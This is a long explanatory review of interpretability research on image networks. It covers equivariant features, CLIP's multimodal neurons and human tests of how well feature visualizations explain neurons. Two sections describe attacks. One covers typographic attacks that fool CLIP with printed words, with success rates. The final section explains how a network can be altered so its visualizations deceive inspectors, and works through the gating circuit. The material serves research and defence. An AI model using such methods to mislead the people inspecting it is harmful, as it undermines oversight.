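| Small convolutional network, drawn shapes | 17.6% | 99.3% |
| Vision transformer, drawn shapes | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 90.8% | 94.2% |
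| Vision transformer, blood cells | 77.7% | 88.3% |

The result for the small network is striking, but in the large networks most of the activation pattern stayed the same when the image was rotated. The matrix accounted for about 62%, 37% and 48% of the part that changed. These results support the idea that rotating an image has a roughly linear effect inside a network, but they don't show that the network contains rotated copies of individual features.

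Simple classifiers recognized properties of the images better when they used the new method's output than when they used that of ordinary sparse autoencoders. On the drawn shapes, the new method's output also worked better than that of group crosscoders. However, the method often reconstructed the activations less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic also object that a group crosscoder's dictionary grows in proportion to the number of transformations, whereas their method needs only one or two matrices.

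Their method may suit early vision less well. It trains the autoencoder to turn the activations for a rotated image back into those for the original. But a photograph of a leftward curve can be either an original or a rotated photograph of an upward curve, and the autoencoder can't reconstruct both originals from the same activations. The experiments didn't include InceptionV1.

### Measuring equivariance in many networks

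Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, set out to replace the manual inspection of 2020 with a number. For each channel c of a layer, they rotate the image and look for the channel c′ whose original response, rotated, correlates best with the new response of c:

max over c′ of corr(f(g·x)_c, g·f(x)_c′)

The g on the right-hand side only rotates a channel's grid of activations. If the best match for channel c is another channel, the layer has something like a rotated copy of c. If the best match is c itself, c is invariant to the rotation.

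A small network trained on handwritten digits had much more equivariance than invariance in its early and middle layers. The amount of equivariance was similar whether the digits were always upright or appeared at four orientations, until late in the network. Six large ImageNet models also had more equivariance than invariance in those layers. Inception-v3, a successor of InceptionV1, was among the models with the most rotation equivariance before the final layers, while two networks without the usual convolutional design had less.

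This is the most direct numerical support for the claim that rotated copies are common outside InceptionV1. However, it needs a baseline, because the search for the best match includes channel c itself, so the equivariance score can never be lower than the invariance score, and searching hundreds of channels will find some correlation by chance. The method also handles only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. With ten evenly spaced curve detectors, a 90-degree rotation falls halfway between two of them, so none would match exactly. The measure could therefore overstate equivariance in some layers and understate it in others.

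Rotation equivariance in these intermediate layers had little correlation with accuracy across the six models. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) found a strong relationship at the output. It measured how fast the outputs of 410 classifiers change as the image begins to shift, rotate or shear. The outputs of more accurate models changed less, whatever their architecture, and model size, training data and training method often mattered more than design changes meant to improve equivariance. Both findings can hold because a network can have rotated copies of a feature in its early layers and still give a different answer for a tilted photograph. In the comparison by Bruintjes and colleagues, the networks with the most rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers had the least in the final one.

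Gruver and colleagues trace much of the remaining error to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a sampling grid appears as a false coarse pattern. Downsampling causes aliasing, and so do operations like the ReLU, which add fine detail to a signal. Aliasing could be part of why the curve neurons respond erratically to barely visible changes in a drawing.

The method assumes that rotating an image only rotates each channel's grid. In hidden layers, activity also passes from one neuron to another when a curve turns, and the method would count this as error. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) avoids the assumption by comparing how a layer's responses to different images relate to each other. Suppose three neurons give (3, 0, 1) for one image and (1, 2, 0) for another. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3. If both images turn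 and the activations move one place, they become (1, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 2), which also give 3. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the full tables of these sums, one for each pair of images, before and after the transformation. It equals 1 if a layer is exactly equivariant in this way.

They compared the measures on networks that process sets of points. Lower numbers should mean a more equivariant network.

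| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated data | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotated data | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie derivative ranks the untrained network first, because its features barely respond to its input, and ranks the network that is equivariant by design last. CKA gives the expected order. In further experiments on six tasks, training on rotated examples usually increased equivariance in the last layer, though not for adding color to grayscale photographs. A CKA of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of equivariance, and CKA can't be used to identify which neurons are copies of which.

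The average weights of a layer provide more indirect evidence. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues, 2025) averaged all the kernels in each layer of networks including VGG-16 and Inception-V3. Individual neurons favor particular directions, but the averages looked nearly the same after rotations and reflections. The exceptions were the first layer and layers where uneven padding at the image's edges skewed the weights. The symmetry appeared only with training. It was high in networks that classify objects, scenes or house numbers, and low in one trained to count heads.

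Complete families of rotated features would produce this balance, since their directions cancel out. But kernels that don't form families could also balance on average. Rotated Gabor filters are easiest to see in the first layer, yet its average kernel was less symmetric than those of later layers, which is a reason not to read too much into the measure.

### Why a network would learn copies

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network that is equivariant as a whole must also be equivariant layer by layer. One example is a fully connected classifier whose answers never change when an image is mirrored. Mirroring the image has the same effect on the first layer as mirroring that layer's filters, so a second network with mirrored first-layer filters would compute the same function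 as the original.

Suppose the network is identifiable, meaning that two sets of weights can compute the same function only if they differ in trivial ways, such as the order of the neurons. The mirrored filters must then be the original filters in a different order, so each filter is either symmetric or has a mirrored copy among the others. The theorem extends this conclusion to all layers, excluding inactive or redundant neurons.

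The researchers illustrated the result with small networks trained on photographs 32 pixels wide, adding a penalty during the second half of training for treating mirrored images differently. In networks with the tanh activation function, the first-layer filters were mostly symmetric or came with a mirrored copy, sometimes with its signs reversed. Networks with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, had many filters paired with their own negatives instead. Such pairs let a signal pass through unchanged, because

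σ(x) − σ(−x) = x

where σ is the activation function. The ReLU satisfies the same equation, which is one reason why nobody has proved identifiability for deep ReLU networks such as InceptionV1.

The theorem could explain only part of the catalogue, because it applies to symmetries of the whole network. Mirroring a photograph of a dog leaves its category unchanged, so the theorem could help explain the mirrored pairs in the middle layers. But ImageNet photographs are mostly upright, so training on them does little to make a classifier treat an upside-down dog like an upright one. The rotated curve detectors need a different explanation, perhaps that edges and curves occur at every angle even in upright photographs. The experiment with handwritten digits fits this explanation, since the early layers showed similar rotation equivariance whether or not the digits were rotated.

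## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

Some of the Circuits researchers later applied their methods to the end of a very different network, OpenAI's CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported "multimodal" neurons, which respond to one subject, such as Spider-Man, in photographs, drawings and images of written words. The researchers didn't trace these neurons back to the pixels as they had done with curve detectors, so the evidence mostly concerns what makes the neurons fire and how CLIP's output depends on them.

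### A network trained on captions

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining, consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures from the internet and their captions. If u is the embedding of a picture and v the embedding of a caption, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

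sim = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Training raises this similarity score for a picture and its own caption and lowers it for a picture and other pictures' captions. It uses no list of categories. To classify a photograph, researchers write a caption for each candidate category, such as "A photo of a dog", and pick the one with the highest score. They call this zero-shot classification because it needs no further training.

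Matching images to captions takes different knowledge from labeling objects. The caption of a photograph taken in a stadium may name the sport or even the player, and the caption of a political speech usually depends on who is speaking. Text encoders tend to develop features for topics. Goh and colleagues suggest that the image encoder had to develop visual counterparts because those topic features would otherwise have had nothing to match.

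"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines four versions of CLIP and concentrates on a mid-sized one, RN50-x4. This model's image encoder is a convolutional network, so a neuron is one channel, as in InceptionV1. The paper studies the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons. Only a pooling step follows this layer, combining the positions in the image to produce the embedding.

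### Families of subjects

The researchers used feature visualizations and dataset examples, as in the Circuits thread. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which words activated each neuron most.

They also had to change feature visualization, because a neuron that responds to faces, buildings and text tends to produce a jumble of all three or only one of them. Their solution starts with a set of images on a theme, such as faces. A simple classifier learns to separate these from ordinary photographs using the activations g(x) of an earlier layer, which gives a list of weights w. The optimization then maximizes

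f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where f is the neuron's response as a function of the earlier layer, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The product g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) estimates how much each earlier neuron contributes to the response, much like the attribution used for curve detectors. The second term therefore rewards images in which the contributions come from earlier neurons connected with the theme.

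| Family | Examples of what its neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Regions | place names, architecture, clothing, faces and the right part of a world map |
| People | a public figure's face, caricatures, name and associates |
| Emotions | facial expressions, body language and words such as "joy" |
| Person traits | age, gender, mustaches |
| Art styles | ways of drawing, rendering or photographing a picture |
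| Fictional universes, brands, religions, holidays | names, symbols, characters and decorations |
| Time | a season, a day, a year or an era |
| Counting and color | several copies of one thing, or objects of one color |
| Typographic | letter patterns such as "-ing" |
| Abstract concepts | subjects that fit none of the other families |

"Family" has a looser meaning here than in early vision. The tests that support the early families rely on transformations such as rotation, which turns an image of one curve into an image of another. Region neurons have no equivalent test, because no such transformation turns an image of Canada into one of Australia. The chart of families also mixes neurons from four models.

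In a sample of 50 neurons from the layer, the researchers judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be from 64% to 88%. The same people also proposed the labels and judged the neurons.

The size of a family, such as the region neurons, depends on its definition. For 64 neurons, or 2.5%, the five words that produced the strongest response were all explicitly geographic. But this count misses a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey". The researchers estimate that about 4% of neurons are regional, or up to 8% if the count includes neurons with a region as a secondary subject.

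### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

Neuron 244, the Spider-Man neuron, was the first multimodal neuron Goh and colleagues noticed. They compare it with a cell in the human brain that responds to the actress Halle Berry, and with a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people.

| Type of image | Human cell | CLIP neuron 244 | InceptionV1 neuron 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, spiders | faces |
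| Drawings | sketches of Halle Berry | comics, spider-themed icons | no significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | no significant response |

The researchers give examples but don't report an average activation for each type of image, so one can't tell whether the word "spider" excites the neuron as much as a photograph does. The examples do show that the neuron represents more than a person. A spider and a man in a red and blue costume look nothing alike, but captions for both contain the word "spider". The neuron also responds to heroes and villains from the films and comics.

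The most thoroughly measured person neuron is the one for Donald Trump, the only person for whom the group found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images across the neuron's full range of activations, including negative values before the ReLU, and sorted them by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. These included caricatures, effigies and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

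This plot shows that a strong response reliably indicates the subject, but like the similar plot for curve detectors, it doesn't show how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses. The researchers therefore also searched the internet for photographs of eleven named people giving a speech at a microphone, kept those with a clear view of the face, and measured the neuron's median response to each person. Trump's photographs produced the strongest response, while those of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, produced weaker ones. Since the setting was the same for everyone, microphones and podiums can't explain the difference.

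In the original sample, four pictures connected with Black or gay rights pushed the neuron's response below zero. The researchers checked this on 20 new images, the top ten results each for "black rights" and "gay rights". Most gave responses of about −3 to −6 standard deviations, and specific symbols such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. gave the more negative values.

Goh and colleagues conclude that a person neuron responds to many things associated with a person, and most strongly to the person. This description fits the measurements better than the name "Trump neuron" does, because most people CLIP recognizes have no neuron of their own, and the Trump neuron also helps represent Pence.

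### Concept cells in the human brain

The comparison with Halle Berry goes back to a 2005 paper by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues. They recorded single cells in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region that includes the hippocampus, using electrodes that doctors had placed in epilepsy patients. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, one hippocampal cell fired for pictures of Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. Neuroscientists now often call such cells concept cells.

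Some of the recorded brain cells have close parallels in CLIP. The recordings include cells for Bill Clinton and *Star Wars*, and CLIP has neurons for Trump and *Star Wars*. CLIP has no exact equivalent of the well-known Jennifer Aniston cell, but it has a neuron for the TV series *Friends* that fires for her. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, adds that cells in the same brain region respond to emotions and animals.

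These matches are less surprising than they sound, because the researchers could search thousands of CLIP neurons for counterparts to a few famous cells, and celebrities get a lot of attention from people and in internet captions. Quiroga connected his cells with memory, whereas CLIP's image encoder processes one picture at a time and stores nothing about it afterwards. Goh and colleagues warn that the term "concept neurons" might lead people to overinterpret the artificial neurons. They prefer to compare these neurons to the topic features of language models, which respond to a subject and to whatever tends to occur with it.

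### Adding up emotions

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. To find out how the image encoder represents the rest, the researchers simplified the last step of the network. Ignoring the positions in the image and the lengths of the vectors, the match between an image and a text is approximately

x_img · (W x_text)

where x_img is the list of neuron activations, x_text is the text embedding and W is a fixed table of weights. For a given text, W x_text is a list of weights, one for each image neuron. The researchers calculated these lists for several prompts per emotion, such as "i am feeling jealous", and then looked for the few neurons that best distinguish one emotion from the others.

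The results read like simple sums. Jealous is success plus grumpy, bored is relaxed plus grumpy, and intimate is soft smile plus heart minus sick. With invented activations and every weight set to 1, the calculation works like this:

| Image | Success | Relaxed | Grumpy | Match with "jealous" | Match with "bored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Because the formula is a strong simplification, the researchers checked the published sums by giving the network a blank image, artificially raising the activation of the neuron with the largest weight, and confirming that the match with the emotion word increased. This is causal evidence for only one neuron in each sum. They also manually removed the neurons that respond to pairs of letters, so the published sums are tidier than the calculated ones.

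Some of the sums contain troubling associations. The sum for "accepted" includes an LGBT neuron, the one for "confident" includes a neuron for overweight people, and the one for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture. Someone looking only at the network's outputs would be unlikely to check for these associations, and finding them is one of the practical benefits of the catalogue.

A test on ImageNet further supports treating neurons as useful units. A linear classifier using only about three neurons per category included the correct category among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images, which is poor by modern standards but impressive for so few neurons.

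### A written word changes the answer

If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name on a different object might change how the network classifies that object. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed testing this after noticing that the network used text in images to classify them. The researchers stuck handwritten labels on household objects and found that these "typographic attacks", as they call them, often changed the classification.

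To measure how often the attack works, they printed a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the results with a linear classifier on top of CLIP. Before the attack, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the images. An attack succeeded if the target category became the top answer, and images that already had this answer didn't count.

| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
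|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached a 97% success rate. The researchers chose the words for these attacks by looking for neurons that are sensitive to text and trying short category names until they found ones that worked. The figures therefore show how vulnerable the classifier can be, but not how often a random word would fool it.

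The words used in these attacks help show whether a neuron encodes a subject or only responds to its name. Three of the four texts don't name the target category. For example, "$$$" shares no letters with "piggy bank", so a neuron couldn't link the two by spelling. OpenAI attributes this attack to finance neuron 1330, which responds to both piggy banks and the string. The neuron therefore links them by subject, as expected under the multimodal interpretation. However, its activation alone doesn't show whether the subject is pictured or only written about.

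The attack also doesn't show that CLIP loses information about the object. An ImageNet classifier assigns each image one of 1,000 categories, and none of them means "a dog with the word trash on it", so "dog" and "trash" each describe only part of the picture. Testing whether information about the dog survives requires examining the network's internal activations or its full embedding.

### Separating words from things

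Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first tested whether the image encoder connects written words with what they mean. Without using the text encoder, they matched each photograph with pictures of category names printed on a white background. The correct name ranked first for 15.6% of photographs of places and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 0.3% and 0.1% by chance. This supports the claim that written words and photographs share part of their representation, and it doesn't rely on hand-picked neurons. The shared part is limited, however, since matching with the text encoder was correct for 37.3% and 56.7% of the same photographs.

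In a further test with pictures of random letter strings, CLIP found the matching text among 20,000 candidates 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. Since the random strings mean nothing, CLIP must also represent spelling separately from meaning. This agrees with the 2021 catalogue's typographic neurons, which respond to letter patterns.

To separate the two abilities, Materzyńska and colleagues trained projections, matrices that keep some directions of the embedding and discard others. One keeps what is useful for matching pictures of text with the text itself, and works best with only 64 of the embedding's 512 dimensions. Another, called "forget to spell", maps a photograph close to the same photograph with a word printed on it.

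To see why this is possible even if some neurons respond to both words and things, suppose one neuron fires for pizza in any form and a second fires for any printed text.

| Image | Pizza neuron | Text neuron | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a pizza | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| The word "pizza" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The projection multiplies the activations by (0.71, −0.71) and adds the results, which removes the written word and keeps most of the photograph. The pizza neuron gives 1 for both images, so the difference between them must come from other neurons. A purely multimodal neuron could therefore exist in a network whose full embedding still distinguishes words from things.

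On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, the forget-to-spell projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. On a larger test with words printed on ImageNet photographs, the gain was smaller, from 33.0% to 40.6%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, so the projection only partly separates written words from visual content.

The layers where CLIP picks up written words are easier to identify in versions that use a vision transformer. In these networks, an extra list of numbers, called the class token, collects information from the patches of the image and becomes the embedding. Components called attention heads determine how much each patch contributes. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed the wrong category name on photographs and trained simple classifiers to recover the object and the printed word from the class token at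 each layer. Information about the object built up gradually and was still recoverable at the end. Information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network, then rose steeply, and by the end the classifiers identified the word with over 99% accuracy.

Hufe and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. They printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the network. As a causal test, they changed the share α of attention that these heads give to the class token, leaving 1 − α for the patches. Raising α weakened the attack, and lowering it strengthened the attack.

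Switching off selected heads, at most about a tenth of the total, improved accuracy under attack by up to 22% on a 100-category version of ImageNet and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than 1%. The heads were selected using accuracy on attacked images, so some gain on similar images was expected, but switching off the same heads also helped with photographs of real written labels.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, reached a similar result without using labels to choose the heads. They used a separate sparse dictionary for each attention head and found that some heads have features mostly about objects, while others have features mostly about text. They left the many heads in between unclassified. Moving the text heads' attention away from image patches improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% across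 five versions of CLIP and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%. Another version of the method suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text.

These experiments suggest that transformers pass words and objects to the output partly through different components, and that the two affect the same answer only late in the network. They don't show this for RN50-x4, which has no attention heads before its final pooling step. They also don't replace tests on real handwriting, because most of the attacks used computer-printed words. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) provide SCAM, a dataset for such tests that contains photographs of real written labels, copies with the text removed and copies with simulated text. Comparing the versions isolates the effect of the writing.

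### Whether the neuron is the right unit

Studying single neurons can miss some of what CLIP represents. CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighborhood, but in 2021 OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron. Nor did it find that the concept broke down into neurons for "California" and "city". OpenAI suggested that the city is represented by a direction or a more complicated shape in the model's activation space.

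Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied neurons in vision transformers, which lie inside the network's layers and not just before the output. Such a neuron has almost no direct effect on the embedding. Silencing it also reveals little, because many neurons carry the same information and others make up for the loss. They therefore measured what each neuron sends to the output through later attention heads. For a single head, this is

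effect = (Σ p_i · a_i) · r

where p_i is the neuron's activation at patch i, a_i is the head's attention to that patch, and r is a fixed direction in the embedding space. With activations of 4, 0 and 1 and attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the neuron moves the embedding by 2.2 times r. Different heads have different directions, but the researchers found that one direction per neuron was a good approximation to the total.

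The neurons are selective, since each had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, but they don't respond to only one subject. Neuron 2914 of one layer, for instance, has large effects on pictures of both cars and boats. These results count against the idea that one neuron generally represents one concept in CLIP, although the last layer of RN50-x4 may be an exception because its neurons feed the output almost directly.

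Some neurons in CLIP combine subjects in odd ways. Goh and colleagues describe one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They call such neurons conjoined because the subjects share one superficial trait, in this case their spelling, and little else. They suggest that the network may have confused the subjects early in training, but they don't rule out coincidence.

The comparison most unfavorable to neurons comes from Pach and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on a CLIP transformer in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). They scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are. If a_n is the unit's activation for image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s_nm is the similarity of images n and m according to a separate vision model, the score is a weighted average over pairs:

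score = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, but with that divisor a unit active on only a few images could never score close to 1, and many did. The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01. The best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, even when the dictionary was no larger than the layer. In a study with 71 people, the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time on which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing.

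This large gap comes partly from how the score is calculated. The original units are coordinates of the class token, which can be positive or negative, so an ordinary image can lie near the middle of the range after rescaling. Suppose a unit's rescaled activation is 1 for ten koala photographs and 0.5 for 990 unrelated images. Its ten strongest images all show koalas, but its score is only about 0.0004, because the unrelated pairs outweigh the koala pairs. If the activation were 0 for the other 990 images, as it would be for a sparse feature, the score would be 1. The neurons in RN50-x4's last layer come after a ReLU, so their activations could be more like those of a sparse feature.

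The score also penalizes neurons for being multimodal. The vision model used for comparison would rate a spider, a man in costume and a printed word as dissimilar. Liu and colleagues even use low similarity among a feature's images as a sign that the feature concerns text. A low score can therefore mean that a unit responds to several subjects or that it responds to one subject in several forms.

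Better evidence for the autoencoder features comes from changing them. Pach and colleagues gave a plain white image to LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder, and asked for a short love poem. As they increased a pencil feature's activation, the poem became one about pencils. For 1,000 features, they also asked for a one-word description of the white image and compared the word with the pictures that activate the feature most. Increasing the feature's activation raised the average similarity from 0.21 to 0.26. Pictures and their correct names average 0.28, and random pairs average 0.19.

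In CLIP's transformers, directions from a learned dictionary are therefore usually a better guide to what the model represents than individual units are. But all of these later experiments used transformers, and none re-examined the Spider-Man or Trump neuron, so the evidence that those neurons respond selectively across types of image still stands.

### What a one-word label leaves out

The labels given to these neurons are less certain than their measured responses. Goh and colleagues examined one of the Africa neurons by sorting over 400 images without seeing how strongly each had activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, mostly depended on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. "Region neuron" therefore describes the strong responses well, but not the more common medium ones.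 Even the choice of region is doubtful. The researchers call it the East Africa neuron, but they also report that it responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", the name of a West African country.

A neuron with a neutral label can also have a harmful association. OpenAI reports that the "Middle East" neuron is associated with terrorism, and that neuron 1257 fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

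Gandelsman and colleagues tested how many text descriptions it takes to approximate a neuron. They expressed each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings, replaced the real directions with these sums, and checked whether CLIP could still classify ImageNet images. With 128 descriptions per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. A label of one or two words covers only a small part of such a description, at least for neurons in the middle of a transformer.

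They also tested whether they could use the longer descriptions to predict CLIP's answers. If the neurons that favor "deer" over "dog" also respond to some unrelated things, adding those things to a picture of a dog should make CLIP more likely to answer "deer". The researchers had a language model write scenes containing those things and an image generator produce the pictures. On average, 23 out of 100 pictures of dogs had the predicted effect, compared with fewer than one when they used randomly chosen neurons. For four other pairs of categories, the figure was five to eight out of 100.

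## How far feature visualizations and example images can be trusted

Researchers named most of the neurons in InceptionV1 and CLIP by looking at images optimized to excite each neuron and the photographs that excite it most. They also looked at weights, and they examined a few families of neurons much more thoroughly. Since 2020, other groups have tested how much people can learn from these pictures, often using InceptionV1.

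The original case for relying on feature visualizations and example images comes from "Zoom In", which argues that everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, and that photographs can reveal other things that activate the neuron. Olah and colleagues consider the two together "already quite a strong argument". Their example is a neuron that detects dog heads facing any direction. Its optimized image shows an anatomically impossible dog, but photographs support the interpretation.

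This argument shows that a pattern can excite a neuron, but not that the same pattern excites it in photographs, where activations are much lower, or that people will identify the right pattern when they look at the image.

### Predicting which photograph excites a neuron

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well feature visualizations and example images help people predict what activates a unit. They showed each participant nine images that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that produce very low activation. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and had to pick the one that activates it strongly.

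Ten people familiar with such networks did this for 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing optimized images and 92% of the time after seeing photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 · accuracy − 1

By this measure, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with optimized images and 84% with photographs.

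A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, gave a similar result, and the experts did no better than the laypeople. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% for optimized images and 73% for photographs. This drop matters for circuit diagrams, which usually represent a neuron by a single optimized image. Units chosen for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, which gives little support to the common suspicion that hand-picking makes published visualizations seem more helpful than they usually are.

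Photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how a network handles natural images. But participants could predict a neuron's response without knowing its cause. One who mistook curve neuron 379 for a clock detector, for example, could still have done well.

Optimized images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the chosen photographs. Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers averaged each unit's activation over the whole image, and an optimized image can repeat a pattern everywhere while a photograph may contain it only once. When they stopped the optimization at the activation level that photographs reach, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. The recognizable patterns in ordinary visualizations therefore come from activations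 well outside the normal range.

Only ten of the 45 units in the first experiment are in layers that the early-vision catalogue covers, and all ten are in mixed3a or mixed3b. The result is good evidence about the method, but it provides little evidence about any one family.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

If optimized images show what causes a unit to activate, they should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 people recruited online. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different place. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible.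 Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Optimized images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Always choosing the copy in which the most prominent object remained visible, without considering the unit, was correct 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

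This is direct evidence against the claim that optimized images give people a special understanding of causes, but it is weaker evidence about early vision. The square was wider than the largest receptive field in mixed3a, and covering one place may barely change the average response of a unit that detects a texture found all over the image. Zimmermann and colleagues found that participants tended to do better when the effects of the two squares differed more. The experiment also left out the 5×5 branches, which contain the ten curve neurons of mixed3b.

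### Newer networks and weaker activations

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether newer networks are easier to interpret, as they might be because a larger network has room to give more features their own neurons. The study used the task of choosing between two photographs and collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units from nine networks. The largest network had 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1, and some networks had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million.

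None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did slightly worse on the most modern designs, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, than on InceptionV1. Researchers originally refined feature visualization on InceptionV1, which may give that network an advantage with optimized images but can't explain the result with photographs. In the two CLIP networks, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones, which fits the CLIP researchers' decision to concentrate on the end of the network.

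The most important result for the catalogue came from a harder version of the task, in which the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones and left the reference images unchanged. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, meaning it still activated the unit more than 99% of images did, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with optimized images. Units that were easy to predict when the test photographs were the most extreme were not reliably easy in the harder task.

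This harder test covered only two versions of ResNet-50, so we don't know how large the drop would be in InceptionV1. A drop could mean that people recognize only the clearest examples of a feature, or that many units respond to several things and the strongest examples show only one of them. In either case, a label that accurately describes the top images may be a poor description of how the unit ordinarily behaves.

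### The cost of checking, and automated descriptions

The researchers estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the 1,056 neurons in the early-vision catalogue would take about 32,000 responses and cost less than $4,000. It would be more useful to give participants each neuron's catalogue label instead of reference images, because this would measure how well people can predict the neuron's response from its label.

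An automated measure would take even less effort. Zimmermann and colleagues released the responses they collected so that others could develop one. In their own first attempts, neither how rarely a unit activates nor how concentrated its response is within an image reliably predicted how well people understood the unit.

Describing units automatically is a separate problem. Network Dissection chooses from a fixed list of labels, while Kalibhat and colleagues used CLIP to find natural-language descriptions. A program given only the strongest images has the same main limitation as a human observer, however fluent its descriptions are. The harder test suggests a better standard, which is whether a description predicts which of two moderately activating images activates the unit more. The similarity score that Pach and colleagues applied to CLIP features in 2025 doesn't meet this standard, because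 it measures whether a unit's images resemble one another, not whether a description of them is correct.

### Networks altered to give false visualizations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations look like almost anything. In one demonstration, they altered InceptionV1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs but its optimized image showed a donut.

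Their method takes advantage of the fact that optimization begins with noise, which looks nothing like a photograph. They added a small classifier whose output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the optimization process. Let F be the response of the feather unit, D the response of a donut unit and k a very large number. Two intermediate units compute

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

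and the deceptive unit outputs A = B + C. The table uses invented responses and k = 1,000.

| Input | F | D | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Photograph of a donut | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
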